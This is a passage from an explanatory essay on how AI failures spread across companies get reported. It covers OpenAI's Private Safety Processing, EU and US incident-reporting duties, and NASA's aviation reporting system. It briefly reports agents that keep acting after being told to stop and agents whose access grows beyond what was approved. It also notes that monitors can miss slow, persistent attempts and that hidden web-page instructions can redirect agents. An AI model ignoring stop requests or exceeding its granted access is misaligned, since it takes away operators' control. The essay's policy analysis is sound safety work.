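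Some business customers have a further protection called zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the safety systems for these customers have judged each interaction separately. The company acknowledges that this can miss serious risks, such as people coordinating across accounts or an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop.

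Its answer is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026 and was then testing with early customers. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in an option still under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity, and its staff can read the content only if the customer chooses to share it. (Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.)

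This arrangement leaves OpenAI and the companies each with only part of the evidence they would need to pool. Suppose an update makes agents ignore a request to stop if the user writes it in Portuguese, and ten companies get two alerts each. OpenAI would receive 20 signals of the same category and could notice the rise, but could not see what language the requests were in. Each company could see the language in its own two cases, but might not know that any other company had alerts. The companies would find the cause only if OpenAI told them about the other alerts and several agreed to share details.

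OpenAI could also have its automated systems compare cases from different customers and report only the features the cases share. Its preview describes looking across related interactions but does not specify whether those interactions can come from different customers. If each customer holds its own key, comparing their cases would be difficult.

The quality of the signals is uncertain too. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details, including on how it will handle false positives. OpenAI's staff can't read a sample of the flagged content to estimate the share of false alarms, so they depend on customers to tell them which alerts were wrong. The decimal comma fault would probably produce no signal, because an agent that misreads a weight is neither misusing the model nor exceeding its authority.

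### Where a report can go

The channels outside the companies differ in who reports and in what counts. None of them obliges anyone to report the decimal comma fault.

| Channel | What triggers a report | Does a pattern of minor events qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A public account of an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Only if someone can present it as an event |
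| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News coverage of a harm, or of a plausible risk of one | Yes in principle, if journalists notice the pattern |
| EU duty for high-risk systems (deferred) | A serious incident | Only if the combined effect is a serious incident |
| EU duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident linked to the model | Only if the combined effect is a serious incident |
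| U.S. practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, or a near-miss | Only if the events together create a foreseeable risk of such an incident |

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether to accept it. Editors can attach later cases to a known incident as "variants" if the same system causes similar harm for the same reason. This helps show the size of a fault that somebody has already recognised and made public.

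The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports automatically. The OECD's definition of an AI incident explicitly covers patterns, since it includes a "series of events". But the monitor depends on press coverage, much as the database does.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company that uses the system must tell the provider and the authorities about such an incident. The deadline is only two days for a "widespread infringement",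 which harms people's collective interests in several member states. A hiring tool that slightly disadvantages thousands of women could therefore qualify, even if no single decision looks serious.

However, the provider needs to find a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, to report such a case. A provider that looks at each rejection separately may never find that link. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk in either category.

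Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These developers serve many companies at once, so the duty suits failures that are spread across customers. But a developer can't track harms that its customers never mention, and the duty does not cover minor faults that remain minor.

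In the United States, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for AI incident response on 16 October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the document uses "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to do so. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines an SI control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. A near-miss is an event that did not go that far but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. The agencies ask companies to share information about incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA.

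Including near-misses improves on the EU's definition because a company can report a weakness before anyone is harmed. The word "significant" still excludes a lot. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University says current monitors are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to raise an alarm. He also describes agents whose access grows step by step until they do far more than anyone approved. A company that assessed each step separately might find nothing to report.

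The definition also excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. An attack that had a small effect on agents at many companies would therefore not count as a control incident, though ordinary cybersecurity rules might cover it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the document is aimed at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. It may also apply to companies that deploy them, but a shop that uses an agent for refunds is not its main audience.

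Two other recommendations address shared faults. After an incident, companies should look for the same failure in similar agents and cross-check their findings with models from outside the family that caused the incident. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that a model from another family will help, but less than companies might expect from a different family.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

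Airlines faced a version of this problem in 1974. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance and descended too early, narrowly missing high ground. The crew reported this to the internal safety programme at United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

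In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead through its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is still running.

NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database. The FAA also encourages pilots to file. Under its Advisory Circular 00-46, it waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, did not act deliberately, and has had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA warns the industry about hazards and publishes lessons from the reports in a newsletter, so pilots can see that somebody reads their reports.

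The American AI practices copy some of this. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so in that respect it resembles NASA. But voluntary guidance can't waive a penalty or block a lawsuit. Some companies may also be less willing to confide in the NSA because it is an intelligence agency.

The reporters also differ. A pilot reports their own mistake to protect their own licence, while an engineer who reports that an agent misreads numbers is describing a defect in their employer's product. To encourage such reports, a government might have to protect the company. That is a larger concession, because the company could then report everything to escape liability. Aviation limits this risk by excluding accidents and letting the FAA act on evidence it finds elsewhere.

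Like any count of complaints, NASA's voluntary reports can't show how often an event occurs. A similar system for AI could have shown that several companies had trouble with decimal commas, but only the developers and their customers could say how many requests were affected.

### The case against wider sharing

Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing transcripts. Companies choose zero data retention because they hold health records, financial data or confidential plans, and many have promised their customers not to pass this information on. If the ten companies exchanged conversations, each would receive the private messages of the other nine companies' customers, and removing names would not fully protect those customers.

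Trade secrets are a second reason for caution. A full record of a failed run may reveal the shop's standing instructions, suppliers and fraud checks. Competitors could also use a list of a model's defects in sales pitches, and attackers could use it to choose targets. A developer therefore has good reason to fix a fault before publishing it, but not to withhold it from customers who are still exposed.

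Legal exposure gives companies a reason to avoid looking for failures. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has been searching its old records, which reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day. A developer that never searched would have fewer incidents to disclose and might look safer.

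The National Law Review expects the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that courts demand. It says the practices do not address legal privilege, which can keep records of an investigation out of court, and suggests that companies investigate under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That advice is sensible for each company, but if they all follow it, outsiders may be unable to read the most thorough accounts of failures.

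Poor reports could also make good ones hard to find. If ten companies each had a monitor like the one that was right about nine of its 1,009 flags, and forwarded every flag, the recipient would get about 10,000 flags, of which 90 would be real failures. Two companies may report the same event, and a developer could receive complaints about its model for failures that a customer's own software caused.

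These objections are much weaker against a monthly count of confirmed cases that also gives the number of requests, the model version and a one-sentence description of each case. The descriptions are needed because a standard form would probably have no field for number format. "Read 1,250 kg as over a tonne" contains no personal data and reveals little about the shop, but 11 such descriptions would be enough to trace the failures to decimal commas. The recipient would still need to be someone that competing companies trust.

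Independent evaluators might see some failures that are spread across companies. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems. Apollo will see flagged behaviours and records of interventions. These evaluators can examine evidence that OpenAI would not publish, but they study OpenAI's own systems, so they are unlikely to hear about problems that surface at other companies, such as a shop refusing to collect a parcel. METR has also examined monitoring at Anthropic and could in principle recognise a weakness that the two companies share, if its agreements with each allow it to use what it learned from the other.
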